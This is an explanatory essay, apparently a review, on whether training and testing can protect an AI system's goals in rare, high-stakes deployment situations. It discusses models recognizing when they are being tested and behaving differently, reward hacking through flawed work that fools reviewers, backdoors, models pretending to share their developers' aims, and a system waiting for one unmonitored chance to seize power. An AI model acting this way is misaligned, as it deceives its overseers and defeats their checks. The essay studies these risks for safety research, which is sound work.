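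Counting how often models mention being tested gives a lower bound on how often they recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested. The benchmark asks models directly whether a text comes from a test. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which nine frontier models had an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 where the model acted as an agent. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

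*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models' activity contains information about the difference, but not that the models act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that benchmark results can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. For instance, a model may notice the format of a benchmark question without changing its behaviour in response.

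The most recent figures are not all worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that the language model Beam mentioned being tested about as often on safety tests as on ordinary deployment prompts, except in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards. The developers caution that a lack of such mentions is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

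An average score can also hide the cases that matter. Suppose 1% of real conversations contain a sign that no test could contain, and all the others look exactly like tests. The AUROC for telling real conversations from tests is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely better than guessing. But in a million real conversations, the system could identify 10,000 as real with certainty.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a follow-up to the post on that shift, proposes testing whether trusted human experts can tell an imitation test from a setting with real access to computers and the internet. A classifier trained on transcripts of their attempts would help them. If they failed, a system of roughly expert ability would probably fail too. The authors do not expect the method to work for clearly superhuman systems. They also see a weakness in it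 at expert level, because language models are unusually good at inferring hidden facts from small amounts of text and might use this skill to decide what to investigate.

A commenter on the post objected that a system may need only one good opportunity and can wait for it. Suppose such an opportunity comes up once in 10 million conversations. A million tests drawn from the same distribution have about a 90% chance of including none, but a billion conversations would include about 100.

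### Behaviour that nobody can judge

Even a perfect search for failures would not help if evaluators could not recognize them. In episode 17 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2022), Daniel Ziegler, who worked on training systems for very high reliability, distinguished two problems. One is avoiding rare catastrophes, and the other is giving a good training signal when it is hard to tell whether an action was good. He credited this division to Christiano.

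Carlsmith gives two examples of the second problem. An AI might take a great many complicated actions in a field its evaluators understand poorly, or the evaluators might want it to be honest but not know how to check. Theorem 5.2 described the risk that a system trained by such evaluators learns to satisfy them instead of telling the truth.

Evaluators' random mistakes do less damage than predictable ones. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of the sound programs an agent writes and half of the flawed ones. Despite these mistakes, sound programs still earn more reward on average. But if the agent can write flawed programs in a polished style that reviewers approve 97% of the time, those programs earn more than sound ones.

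Many tasks are also much easier to check than to do. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, and a computer can verify a fully formalized proof. Feedback fails when a task is hard both to do and to check, or when its consequences take years to appear. The share of such tasks probably rises once systems do work that their evaluators could not have done.

Carlsmith also notes that it is an open question which flaws in a training signal lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour. A system that learned to cheat on some tasks because its evaluators missed the cheating would not necessarily try to seize power given the chance.

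### A false assumption about isolation

Developers can misjudge even situations they have built themselves. *The perilous state of frontier AI* recounts that on July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached production systems that real organizations used for their work. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 earlier evaluation runs. It had meant the tests to be isolated, but they were misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported that month.

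The developers had assumed that nothing a model did in these tests could affect anyone outside. That assumption was false in the three incidents, so situations they had classified as safe tests were real. The incidents occurred in about one run in 47,000. This rate is low and does not measure how serious they were, but anyone who relied on the design of the tests would have expected it to be zero. If developers can be wrong about a boundary they drew themselves, it is reasonable to expect larger errors in their descriptions of deployment, where other people, organizations and software determine most of what happens. To the developers' credit, their own review found the incidents, though only afterwards.

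### Stronger adversaries

More capable systems can also be better at searching for failures, so the search might keep pace with the systems it tests. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors to probe ten other models in simulated scenarios with a tool called Petri. Rewriting the scenarios to be more plausible and adding a classifier that judged their realism each lowered the rate at which the models recognized a test.

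However, capability has not brought robustness by itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) pointed out that all machine-learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attacks, including narrow systems with superhuman skill. A stronger adversary also cannot produce a trigger that nobody can compute. The strongest available adversary may be a copy of the system under test, which might deliberately search badly for triggers if it had the wrong goal. ARC, a research organization that works on alignment theory, hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from a model's internal structure without finding an example, but so far this is a research programme.

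Developers could help settle the question by counting the failures that appear in deployment after an adversary has searched for failures of the same kind, and comparing the rate across generations of systems. A falling rate would suggest that search is keeping up with newer systems, at least for failures that people notice.

### Correcting failures as they appear

Developers do not need a complete set at the start if they can notice failures and add them to the training data. Carlsmith emphasizes how much they can learn this way. Unlike psychologists studying people, developers can run a system on an enormous variety of safe inputs, repeat any worrying case with one detail changed, and see how each step of training alters the results.

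Redwood Research tried a version of the approach in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. The researchers trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, had human attackers look for cases it missed, and trained it on those cases. Afterwards the attackers needed about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with a software tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. Training on failures helped, but attackers could still find a new one in under an hour.

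The method works only if people can see the failure and recover from it. They can do both with an incorrect invoice, but might be able to do neither if a system took control of its own servers, which is the kind of case Carlsmith's argument concerns. Training on the failures that people notice may also teach a system to recognize tests, and the rise in test recognition that Hobbhahn described gives this worry some empirical support.

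Much therefore depends on whether dangerous behaviour tends to appear first in small, recoverable forms. A long record of serious problems that developers had first seen in minor form would support the objection. The strongest evidence against it would be a system that behaved well in every minor case and failed only when the stakes were high, but the failure that revealed this might do great harm.

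### Broad pretraining

Developers pretrain modern language models on vast amounts of text before training them for particular tasks. This text covers banks, break-ins, elections and laboratory accidents, so one might expect few situations to be entirely new to the models. As described earlier, image models improved after pretraining on other data, which suggests that this breadth helps with unfamiliar inputs.

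Broad pretraining text helps mostly with knowledge and skill, though. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, so training on a text about a bank robbery does not reward it for refusing to rob a bank. In terms of the three conditions, broad text extends coverage without supplying feedback about the intended goal. Reading about an option also differs from having it. Breadth may make it easier for a model to recognize tests, since it has read thousands of benchmarks and descriptions of experiments.

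Developers could test the objection by leaving whole kinds of task out of behavioural training but not out of the pretraining text. If the system behaved as well on those tasks as on the ones it had practised, knowledge from text would seem to be enough to extend a goal to tasks it had not practised. A fair test would need tasks that the system could not recognise as tests.

### Whether the intended goal generalizes

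A system might also keep pursuing the intended goal in situations that no set covered. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He also points out that some complex projects, such as the Moon landing, succeed at the first attempt that counts. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that a system's motivations need to produce safe behaviour only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, which is an easier task than ensuring safe behaviour in the worst case over all possible inputs.

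One weakness of the comparison with Bob is that we have seen how people like him behave when they could safely harm a friend, but nobody has comparable experience with capable AI systems. Carlsmith himself leaves several concerns open, including that a system with long-term aims may find a harmful plan that its scruples happen not to rule out, and that it may only pretend to share its developers' aims.

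The small experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Some of the larger language models kept solving the mathematics problems, but agents that differed only in their random seed sometimes acquired different goals.

In a more direct experiment, researchers would choose a pair of goals and remove from the training data every situation in which the two would lead to different actions. They would then train systems of increasing size on the remaining data and test them on the removed situations. If larger systems chose the intended goal more often across many pairs, the case for expecting the same in deployment would be much stronger. The researchers would have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous options, so they would still have to infer how a system would behave with the real ones.

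## Wider sets and what each leaves out

A rule can describe a set without naming its members, so the set can contain situations that nobody has listed. Researchers have proposed several rules that describe sets much larger than a ball around the training data. Whether such a set protects a goal still depends on coverage, search and feedback.

### Every sufficiently diverse distribution

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, define a set without reference to the training distribution. They fix a domain X, meaning all the inputs that could come up, and include every distribution over it that is spread out enough:

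U = { Q on X : H(Q) ≥ H(u) − γ }.

Here u is the uniform distribution on X, γ is the permitted gap, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The right answer for each input stays fixed. On a finite domain, H(u) − H(Q) equals the KL divergence of Q from u, so the set is a KL ball of radius γ around u rather than P. The entropy condition excludes distributions that concentrate on a model's few mistakes.

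The main theorem of Loukas and colleagues assumes a classifier that reaches the same error rate, below one half, whatever distribution it trains on. Training on the uniform distribution then gives the lowest worst-case error over the set, for every γ. A model with 1% error on P can be wrong throughout a region that has 1% of P's probability, and that region may cover most of the domain, whereas a model with 1% error on the uniform distribution is wrong on only 1% of the domain. Loukas and colleagues note that the theorem does not account for inductive bias or finite-sample error.

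This is attractive for goals. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of a maze's 100 cells, it is away from the corner in 99% of levels, so training needs no adversary to find those levels.

The result is weaker for a single rare, decisive situation. Suppose the domain has a million situations and a system with the wrong goal fails in exactly one of them. A distribution that gives this situation probability s, and spreads the rest evenly, belongs to the set only if

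s ln(s/v) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − v)) ≤ γ, with v = 0.000001.

For γ = 1, the largest possible s is about 9.5%, so the set excludes every distribution in which the situation is more common than that, even though the situation is in the domain. A system could therefore fail there every time and still meet a guarantee of at most 10% errors. Loukas and colleagues give a simpler upper limit on the worst-case error, (γ + ln 2)/ln(1/r), where r is the error under the uniform distribution. This limit is 12.3% in this example and 2.5% if the domain has 10³⁰ situations, so a single situation can contribute less error as the domain grows. The set includes the distribution that consists of the decisive situation alone only when γ reaches about 13.8, the logarithm of a million, and it then contains every distribution over the domain. An agent that steered towards one particular opportunity would produce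 the kind of concentrated distribution that a small γ rules out.

What "uniform" means also depends on how the developer describes the domain. Images drawn uniformly over pixel values are almost all noise, unlike images drawn uniformly over types of scene. Loukas and colleagues leave developers to make this choice using prior knowledge of the task, and suggest "all natural objects" for very large models.

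Developers rarely have uniform samples, so the paper also tests an approximation that estimates how common each training example is and gives rare examples more weight, up to a cap. On photographs from wildlife cameras that were not in the training data, a score that counts every species equally was 31.0 with ordinary training, 31.5 with the approximation and 35.5 with its best variant. Accuracy seems to rise too, but for every version of its method the paper lists the same accuracy on familiar and new cameras, which looks like a copying error. The experiment most like a proxy goal used handwritten digits whose colour predicts the right answer in training and mostly the wrong one afterwards. Ordinary training got 10% right and the best variant got 37%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On some datasets, the estimates of each example's rarity were too poor to help at all.

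### Distributions that a generator can produce

Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, build the set from a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, extend the method to other generators. In both papers the set is

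U = { P_θ : J(θ, P) ≤ ε },

where P_θ is the distribution of samples from a generator with parameters θ, and J measures how badly the generator reproduces the training data. Training alternates between two steps. First, an adversary adjusts the generator so that its samples are hard for the current model, with a penalty that grows whenever J exceeds ε. Then the model trains on samples from the adjusted generator.

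The set can extend beyond the support of P. Wen and Yang prove that a limit on J also limits the KL divergence of P from P_θ, the direction that stayed finite when a new disease appeared in the hospital example. A generator that gives half its probability to entirely new situations and divides the other half as P does has a divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69. The limit therefore restricts how much of the old data a generator may drop but barely restricts what it may add. Whether the additions are realistic depends on the generator's inductive bias.

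The evidence comes mainly from forecasting the carbon emissions of electricity. The researchers trained on California's data for 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 combinations of region and year. Their method had an average squared error of 0.0163, compared with 0.0230 for the best rival, 0.0288 for an ordinary KL ball and 0.0450 for ordinary training. In the worst test its error was 0.0509, compared with 0.0946 for ordinary training. These gains are large, but the training set had only 438 sequences. The 2026 paper reports the same averages as the 2025 one, so it adds new rivals and an image task but does not independently replicate the forecasts. Distance from the training data was also a poor guide to difficulty. All methods did worst on Queensland's 2023 data, although its 2021 data were further from the training data by the papers' own measure.

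Wen and Yang acknowledge that a generator of limited capacity may miss the real worst case. They call a generator Γ-expressive if it can come within distance Γ of every possible test distribution, and they show that the search error grows in proportion to Γ. To know Γ, a developer would have to know the possible test distributions, and the set was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Suppose a developer fitted such a generator to CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. J does not rule out levels with the coin elsewhere, but the adversary learns only from samples it has drawn. If none of those samples has the coin elsewhere, the adversary gets no signal that such levels would be hard for the agent.

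Invented situations also need right answers, and the source of those answers varies. In forecasting, a generated sequence ends with the value to be predicted, so the generator supplies the answer. A game simulator could compute the reward for a generated level. For a generated dilemma about money or power, a person or another model would have to judge what the system should have done.

### Shifts that a simple rule describes

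With a large radius, impossible levels can crowd out the few levels that separate two goals, as an earlier example showed. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) addresses a similar problem by limiting the adversary to groups that a simple rule can pick out. The method assumes that some group will become more common in deployment and that a few features, such as the background or the lighting, define that group.

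"Bitrate" is the length of the rule. Twenty yes-or-no choices can specify about a million different groups. The 4,795 training images of birds have 2⁴⁷⁹⁵ subsets, and an unrestricted adversary can choose almost any of them. One such subset is the images with randomly wrong labels, which a restricted adversary cannot group together because they share no simple feature. The paper also proves that the error in estimating the worst case from a sample shrinks as the limit on the rule gets tighter.

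In practice the adversary is a second, very small network. It receives the main model's internal features and the true label of each example, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Nobody has to name the groups in advance. Accuracy on the worst group was as follows:

| Method | Birds | Faces | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| Unrestricted reweighting, with a cap | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
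| Simple rules (better of two versions) | 86.4% | 80.9% | 68.9% |
| Named groups | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

According to the abstract, the method matches training with named groups. It nearly did on the comments, but fell 4.7 and 7.5 points short on the other two tasks. On satellite images from later years it did no better than ordinary training, and on tissue slides from new hospitals the difference was within the margin of error.

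The assumption can help with goals in one respect. "The coin is not at the right-hand end" is a simple rule, so if the training data include a few such levels, the adversary could find them without help, even if some other levels have faulty rewards. But the adversary has access only to the features that the main network has learned. An agent that ignores the coin may not represent its position, in which case the rule is not simple for this adversary. Faults that follow a simple pattern, such as a reward that is wrong whenever the cheese is near a wall, would also attract weight. Finally, the set stays within the support of P, so it does not help if no training level has a displaced coin.

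### All interventions on a causal model

Another approach is to list the causes in the environment and require good behaviour however they change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes one decision in an environment described by a causal diagram. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or reversing it. The uncertainty set contains all local interventions on every variable in the environment, and all mixtures of them.

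They prove that if an agent has low regret under every shift in this set, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its policy alone. The errors in the reconstruction shrink to zero as the regret does. The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. The agent need not know which shift has occurred, but its decision must not alter the environment, which excludes games like CoinRun. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the same result for agents whose decisions do alter the environment.

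The proof looks for the point at which a shift changes the agent's decision. Suppose a doctor gives a drug whenever the chance of a disease exceeds one half, and the disease affects an unknown share p of patients. An experimenter considers mixtures in which a share m of patients have the disease and the rest are as before, so the chance is m + (1 − m)p. If the doctor starts giving the drug at m = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. The experimenter has inferred the doctor's belief about the environment from the doctor's choices. Repeating this with other variables and mixtures recovers the whole diagram, including links between variables that the agent never observes.

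It is tempting to conclude that robustness to enough interventions also secures the right goal. The theorem does not support this, because it takes the goal as given. In the example, the experimenter could infer p only from knowing that the doctor's threshold was one half. A doctor who thinks that nobody has the disease and who gives the drug above a chance of 37.5% would switch at the same point. (A mixture of patients who certainly have the disease and patients who certainly do not would reveal the threshold itself, but that means testing the doctor in the situations that matter.)

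Two further steps show why a learned causal model is evidence of capability and not of the intended goal:

1. The theorem applies to any utility function that meets its conditions. An agent with low regret by a proxy goal under every intervention must therefore have learned a causal model too. Where the proxy and the intended goal depend on the same variables, the two agents need the same model.
2. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for any goal that depends on the variables in it, under any of these interventions.

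The second result explains why causal knowledge is so useful. It also explains why a developer who finds a causal model inside a system learns what the system could do but not what it will try to do. Richens and Everitt do not discuss goal misgeneralization, but they point out that an agent could use its model to optimize any objective without further data.

Training on the whole set would still protect behaviour, because an agent with low regret by the intended goal under every intervention behaves well under all of them, whatever it has learned internally. This protection disappears if training leaves out interventions on the one variable that separates the goals, such as the position of the coin.

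The full set grows quickly with the number of variables. A variable with two values has four local interventions, since each value can stay or change. With 20 such variables, and every combination allowed, there are 4²⁰ interventions, or about 1.1 trillion, before counting mixtures. The environments in the paper's simulations had two hidden variables with two values each. Richens and Everitt also list shifts that their framework does not naturally describe, such as a change in which variables exist. A system would face such a shift if it encountered an institution or a technology that did not exist when its developers drew the diagram.

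### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

An adversary that must supply a concrete input cannot supply one that nobody can compute, such as one containing the factors in Christiano's example. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed letting the adversary describe a kind of input instead, such as "The input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". The overseers estimate how likely an input of that kind is and how likely the model would be to act unacceptably on it. Training then penalizes the model by the product of the two probabilities. Nobody can run the model on an input they don't have, so the second estimate must come from examining the network itself. Hubinger therefore made the ability to understand a network's internal workings central to the proposal.

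Latent adversarial training is a cruder method that does without this understanding. As a network processes an input x, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations, h(x). The method perturbs these numbers and trains the network to behave well anyway:

minimize over θ the average over x of max { ℓ(θ, h(x) + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ r }.

For each training input, a search finds the small change δ to the model's activations that makes it behave worst, and an update then reduces the loss under that change. The hope is that some of the perturbed activations resemble those that an unavailable input would cause. If a network represents "this opportunity is real" as a direction in its activations, an adversary can push along that direction without constructing the opportunity.

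In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with perturbing inputs, it usually improved both performance on clean data and robustness to kinds of attack not seen in training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version, in which the adversary pushes language models towards specified harmful behaviour. They report that it removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. It also made models harder to manipulate into harmful answers than a strong earlier method did, with orders of magnitude less computation.

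The backdoor result is the most relevant here because the researchers trained away a failure without supplying its trigger, though they did have to specify what counted as bad behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) later found that latent adversarial training concentrated a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests in fewer internal directions. The trained models were more resistant to attacks computed from other models, but more vulnerable to attacks computed from their own activations.

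Coverage is hard to assess because the radius is a distance between activations, and nobody knows how far a real opportunity would move them. If it moves them by 10 units and training allowed 4, the guarantee does not apply. The ball also contains activations that no input can produce, and training on these may reduce performance for no benefit.

The right answer can also change inside the ball, as it did when a small alteration erased the shadow on a chest scan. Suppose a perturbation makes the network represent "the user asked for a summary" as "the user asked for the file to be deleted". Training penalizes the network for deleting the file, though that would be correct if the user had really asked for it. This hardly matters for gross misbehaviour, because stealing money is wrong under nearly any reading of the prompt, but it matters a good deal for subtle goals such as honesty about uncertain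 facts.

### Shifts in preference data

Language models learn much of their behaviour from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well. The people who made the comparisons may differ from those who later use the system. In *DRO-REBEL*, Sahu and Wells (2025) put Wasserstein, KL and χ² balls around the preference data and train for the worst distribution in the ball. For each type of ball, they reduce the search for that distribution to a simple calculation, so the method adds little complexity. They report better results than earlier methods on mixtures of preferences that were not in the training data.

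They also prove a trade-off in the choice of radius. If the radius shrinks quickly as the number n of comparisons grows, the error in the learned policy falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/2), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. But the ball may then fail to contain the distribution that the data came from. A radius that guarantees that the ball contains it slows the worst-case rate to 1/n^(1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons.

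"Coverage" here concerns only the source of the training data, so the radius is a confidence limit and makes no allowance for later shift. For K groups of users, Sahu and Wells set it to a standard χ² critical value divided by the number of comparisons. With five groups, 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.00095, but covering a group's growth from 20% of users to 40% takes a radius of 0.25. The paper's introduction gives the example of users whose preferences lie entirely outside the region of the training data. The KL and χ² versions exclude that shift at any radius.

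In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) apply the idea to single batches of the model's own answers. In the KL version, an answer with loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(ηL), with η set by the radius, so high-loss answers count for more in the next update. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on problems in other styles. Accuracy improved by 9.17% on one benchmark and 2.49% on another, with almost no extra computation. Their KL radius of 0.01 is mild, since it lets the weight on a tenth of a batch grow only to about 14.5%. The set also leaves out any request that is not in the batch.

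Such methods can keep a model from serving the majority of raters at the expense of everyone else, but they do much less about mistakes that all raters share. If every group of reviewers prefers polished but flawed programs, so does every mixture of the groups, and a worst-case objective still rewards those programs. A larger radius might even reinforce a proxy goal, because it can give more weight to the comparisons in which raters were most reliably fooled.

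### High-stakes scenarios and extra powers

The most direct way to widen a set is to put the missing situations into training. Developers can write or generate scenarios in which a system could evade oversight, gain control of resources or reconsider its aims, and reward it for acting as intended. They can also vary details that should not matter, such as conversation length or setting, so that the system learns to ignore them. This requires no new mathematics, and the scenarios could make up a small share of training.

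The scenarios cover only the decisions their designers thought of. A scenario generator that extrapolates from human writing may also produce many versions of familiar dilemmas and few as strange as those a new technology would create. Nobody has a good account of what "close to the training data" means for text, so developers cannot easily check how much a thousand scenarios cover. A system might learn to be honest, or to be honest only when somebody could check. These behaviors differ only in scenarios where the system believes nobody can check, and a staged scenario may not convince it of that.

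Another proposal is to give the agent extra powers during part of its training. In a grid game where the goal is to reach a coin, the agent might sometimes be able to move the coin, walk through walls, teleport or rewrite any cell. Training encourages it to try actions whose reward it cannot predict. An agent that has come to pursue yellow objects could then create yellow objects that are not coins, get nothing for reaching them, and learn that being yellow is not enough to earn reward.

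The problem with edited mazes was that an edit must happen to change the feature that separates the goals. An agent that can rewrite any cell can move the coin, even if no developer has thought of the coin's position. Developers could get a similar effect by making random changes to the game themselves, but an agent that chooses its own changes may find informative ones sooner. If the agent can always jump straight to the coin, it never learns to play, so training must also include ordinary episodes. The agent might then learn to seek the coin when it has powers and to run right when it has none. One goal is simpler than two, but expecting training to favour it for that reason is again a hope about inductive bias.

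The proposal included a plan for experiments in small grid worlds but no results. For agents that plan with a learned model of the world, its proponents suggest letting the agent imagine, within that model, that it has the powers. The overseers must then reward imagined worlds correctly. In a grid game they need only check for a coin, but if an agent imagines reorganizing a company, they would have to judge which of the imagined companies is a good one.

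### The seven proposals against the three conditions

| Set | Coverage | Search | Feedback | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy distributions | Varied use of a known domain; no concentration on one situation | Even sampling instead of an adversary; can miss rare situations | Assumes a right answer for every input | Sampling a huge domain evenly |
| Generated distributions | Beyond the training support, as far as the generator reaches | Works if the generator sometimes produces a failure | Comes from the generator, a simulator or a judge | Retraining a generator throughout |
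| Simply described groups | Only within the training support | Good for groups the model's features reveal | Tolerates scattered errors but not patterned ones | Low |
| Interventions on a causal model | Every change to the listed variables | Possible for a few variables | Assumes the intended goal is known | Grows exponentially with the variables |
| Perturbed activations | Internal states within a radius of unknown meaning | Fast, though with no guarantee of finding the worst | Assumes the right behaviour survives the perturbation | Moderate |
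| Shifted preference data | Other mixtures of raters and requests | Mostly a short calculation | Repeats mistakes that raters share | Low computing cost, but more data |
| Scenarios and extra powers | What designers imagine or the powers can reach | Depends on the agent's exploration | Needs a correct verdict on each outcome | Building the scenarios or simulator |

None of the seven sets meets all three conditions for the goals of a system in open-ended use. Interventions and extra powers could meet them in a small simulated world with a correct reward, and minimax regret already has a guarantee for such worlds. Extending them to open-ended use would require a list of everything that could change and a trustworthy judgment of every result. Doubling the number of two-valued variables from 20 to 40 raises the number of combined interventions from about a trillion to about 10²⁴.

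Most of the tractable sets are tractable because they cover less. Simple groups and shifted preferences, for example, stay close to data that developers already have. Perturbing activations also takes fairly little compute, but it might reach situations that nobody can construct, which makes it the most promising of the seven for goals. Researchers could check how far it reaches by planting a hidden goal in a model, having a second team run the training without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, and then presenting the trigger. This test would be harder than the 2024 experiments, which withheld the trigger but not a description of the bad behaviour.

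Combining the sets would help with coverage and search. A generator could propose situations, a simple rule could keep it from producing mostly noise, and perturbed activations could stand in for situations that the generator cannot produce. But each of these methods depends on labels, a known utility function, raters or the scenario designers for the right answers. A combination would still need someone to supply those answers, and as the set widened, more of them would concern situations that nobody has experience judging.

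## Keeping deployment inside the set

Developers can restrict a system to conditions that the set already describes, instead of widening the set to contain everything the system might encounter. The company with the chest-scan model could sell it only to hospitals that use the same make of scanner and treat adults, which would exclude the children's clinic. The guarantee then depends on someone enforcing the restriction and noticing when conditions change.

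### Permitted conditions for a self-driving car

Makers of automated vehicles already do this by writing down an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions under which they designed the vehicle to drive itself. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, mentions limits on weather, place, time of day, and kinds of road and traffic. An ODD might permit driving on motorways in one region, by day, at up to 80 km/h.

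According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers must then show that the vehicle can drive safely within the permitted conditions and detect when they no longer hold. They must also show that it can then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by entering a "minimum risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. If they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the permitted conditions, they may have to narrow those conditions further.

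An ODD restricts which situations may occur, whereas an uncertainty set usually also restricts how often they occur. Suppose an ODD permits light rain, and 2% of the training kilometres were rainy. A town where half the kilometres are rainy is within the ODD, but its χ²-divergence from the training data is at least 0.48² / (0.02 × 0.98), or about 11.8. If the developers state only the ODD, the matching uncertainty set contains every distribution over the permitted situations, and its worst case puts all the probability on the worst permitted situation. They must therefore limit the frequencies too, or show that the car is safe in each permitted condition separately. An ODD also lists only conditions somebody thought of, so a mattress on a dry motorway at noon breaks none of the rules above.

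iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* gives the scope of an international standard for writing ODDs. It applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, because the ODD of a level 5 vehicle is unlimited and the vehicle can operate everywhere. An AI agent that takes on whatever its users ask is closer to level 5.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

When nobody can list the permitted conditions, developers could train or program a system to stop in unfamiliar situations and ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained a "weak" agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step. The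 researchers compared methods that asked equally often, since a supervisor's time costs more in some uses than in others.

Five of the methods measured how unsure the agent was of its next move. One had the agent ask for help when the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold, such as the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. Two others used an anomaly detector fitted to observations from the training levels, with one taking the raw image as input and the other the weak agent's internal representation of it.

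With each of the seven methods, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help. But with the first five, it mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after running past the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. A baseline of asking at random moments did significantly better than these five methods and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring in the expert earlier, before the agent has made its mistake.

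To find out how much better a method could do, they trained two more policies on the moved-coin levels themselves, which a developer could not normally do. At each step, these policies chose between the weak agent's move and the expert's. Both beat every other method, and even the expert playing alone. The policy that received the raw image chose the expert's move 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the weak agent's internal representation chose it 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This is probably because the weak agent's representation does not include the coin at all. If so, no detector that relies on this representation can react when the coin moves.

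The expert had trained on the deployment levels, so the setup guaranteed that its advice was good. A developer who has such an expert for a real task already has correct feedback in the situations that matter, which is one of the three conditions for protecting a goal.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and the best possible policies did much better than any they found. The agent has mastered its training tasks, so it gets no chance to learn from them when asking the expert helps. Danesh and colleagues therefore trained a weakened agent on only a few tasks, so that it often failed in ordinary training levels, and used the original agent as its expert. This let them compare, before deployment, ways of deciding when to ask. But to decide how weak to make the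 agent, they needed to know how well the original one did on the deployment tasks. They consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict performance without some knowledge of how the two sets of tasks differ.

### Guarantees from a limited number of questions

An agent that learns by trial and error can't know whether an action it has never tried leads to lasting success or permanent ruin. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a car crash or a serious medical error. They prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking at a substantial rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent can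 do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also collect reward in an environment that never resets. At each step, their algorithm proposes an action and looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it follows its own proposal. Over T steps, the number of questions and the agent's shortfall from the mentor's reward both grow roughly like

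T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Per step, both therefore fall towards zero.

None of the agent's errors has to be reversible, which is the main attraction of the result. In exchange, it needs assumptions about the mentor, about similarity and about which situations arise:

- The mentor is always available, answers before the agent acts, and follows a fixed policy from a class the agent knows. The mentor may be imperfect, but then the guarantee is only that the agent does nearly as well. If polished but flawed programs fool the mentor, they may fool the agent too.
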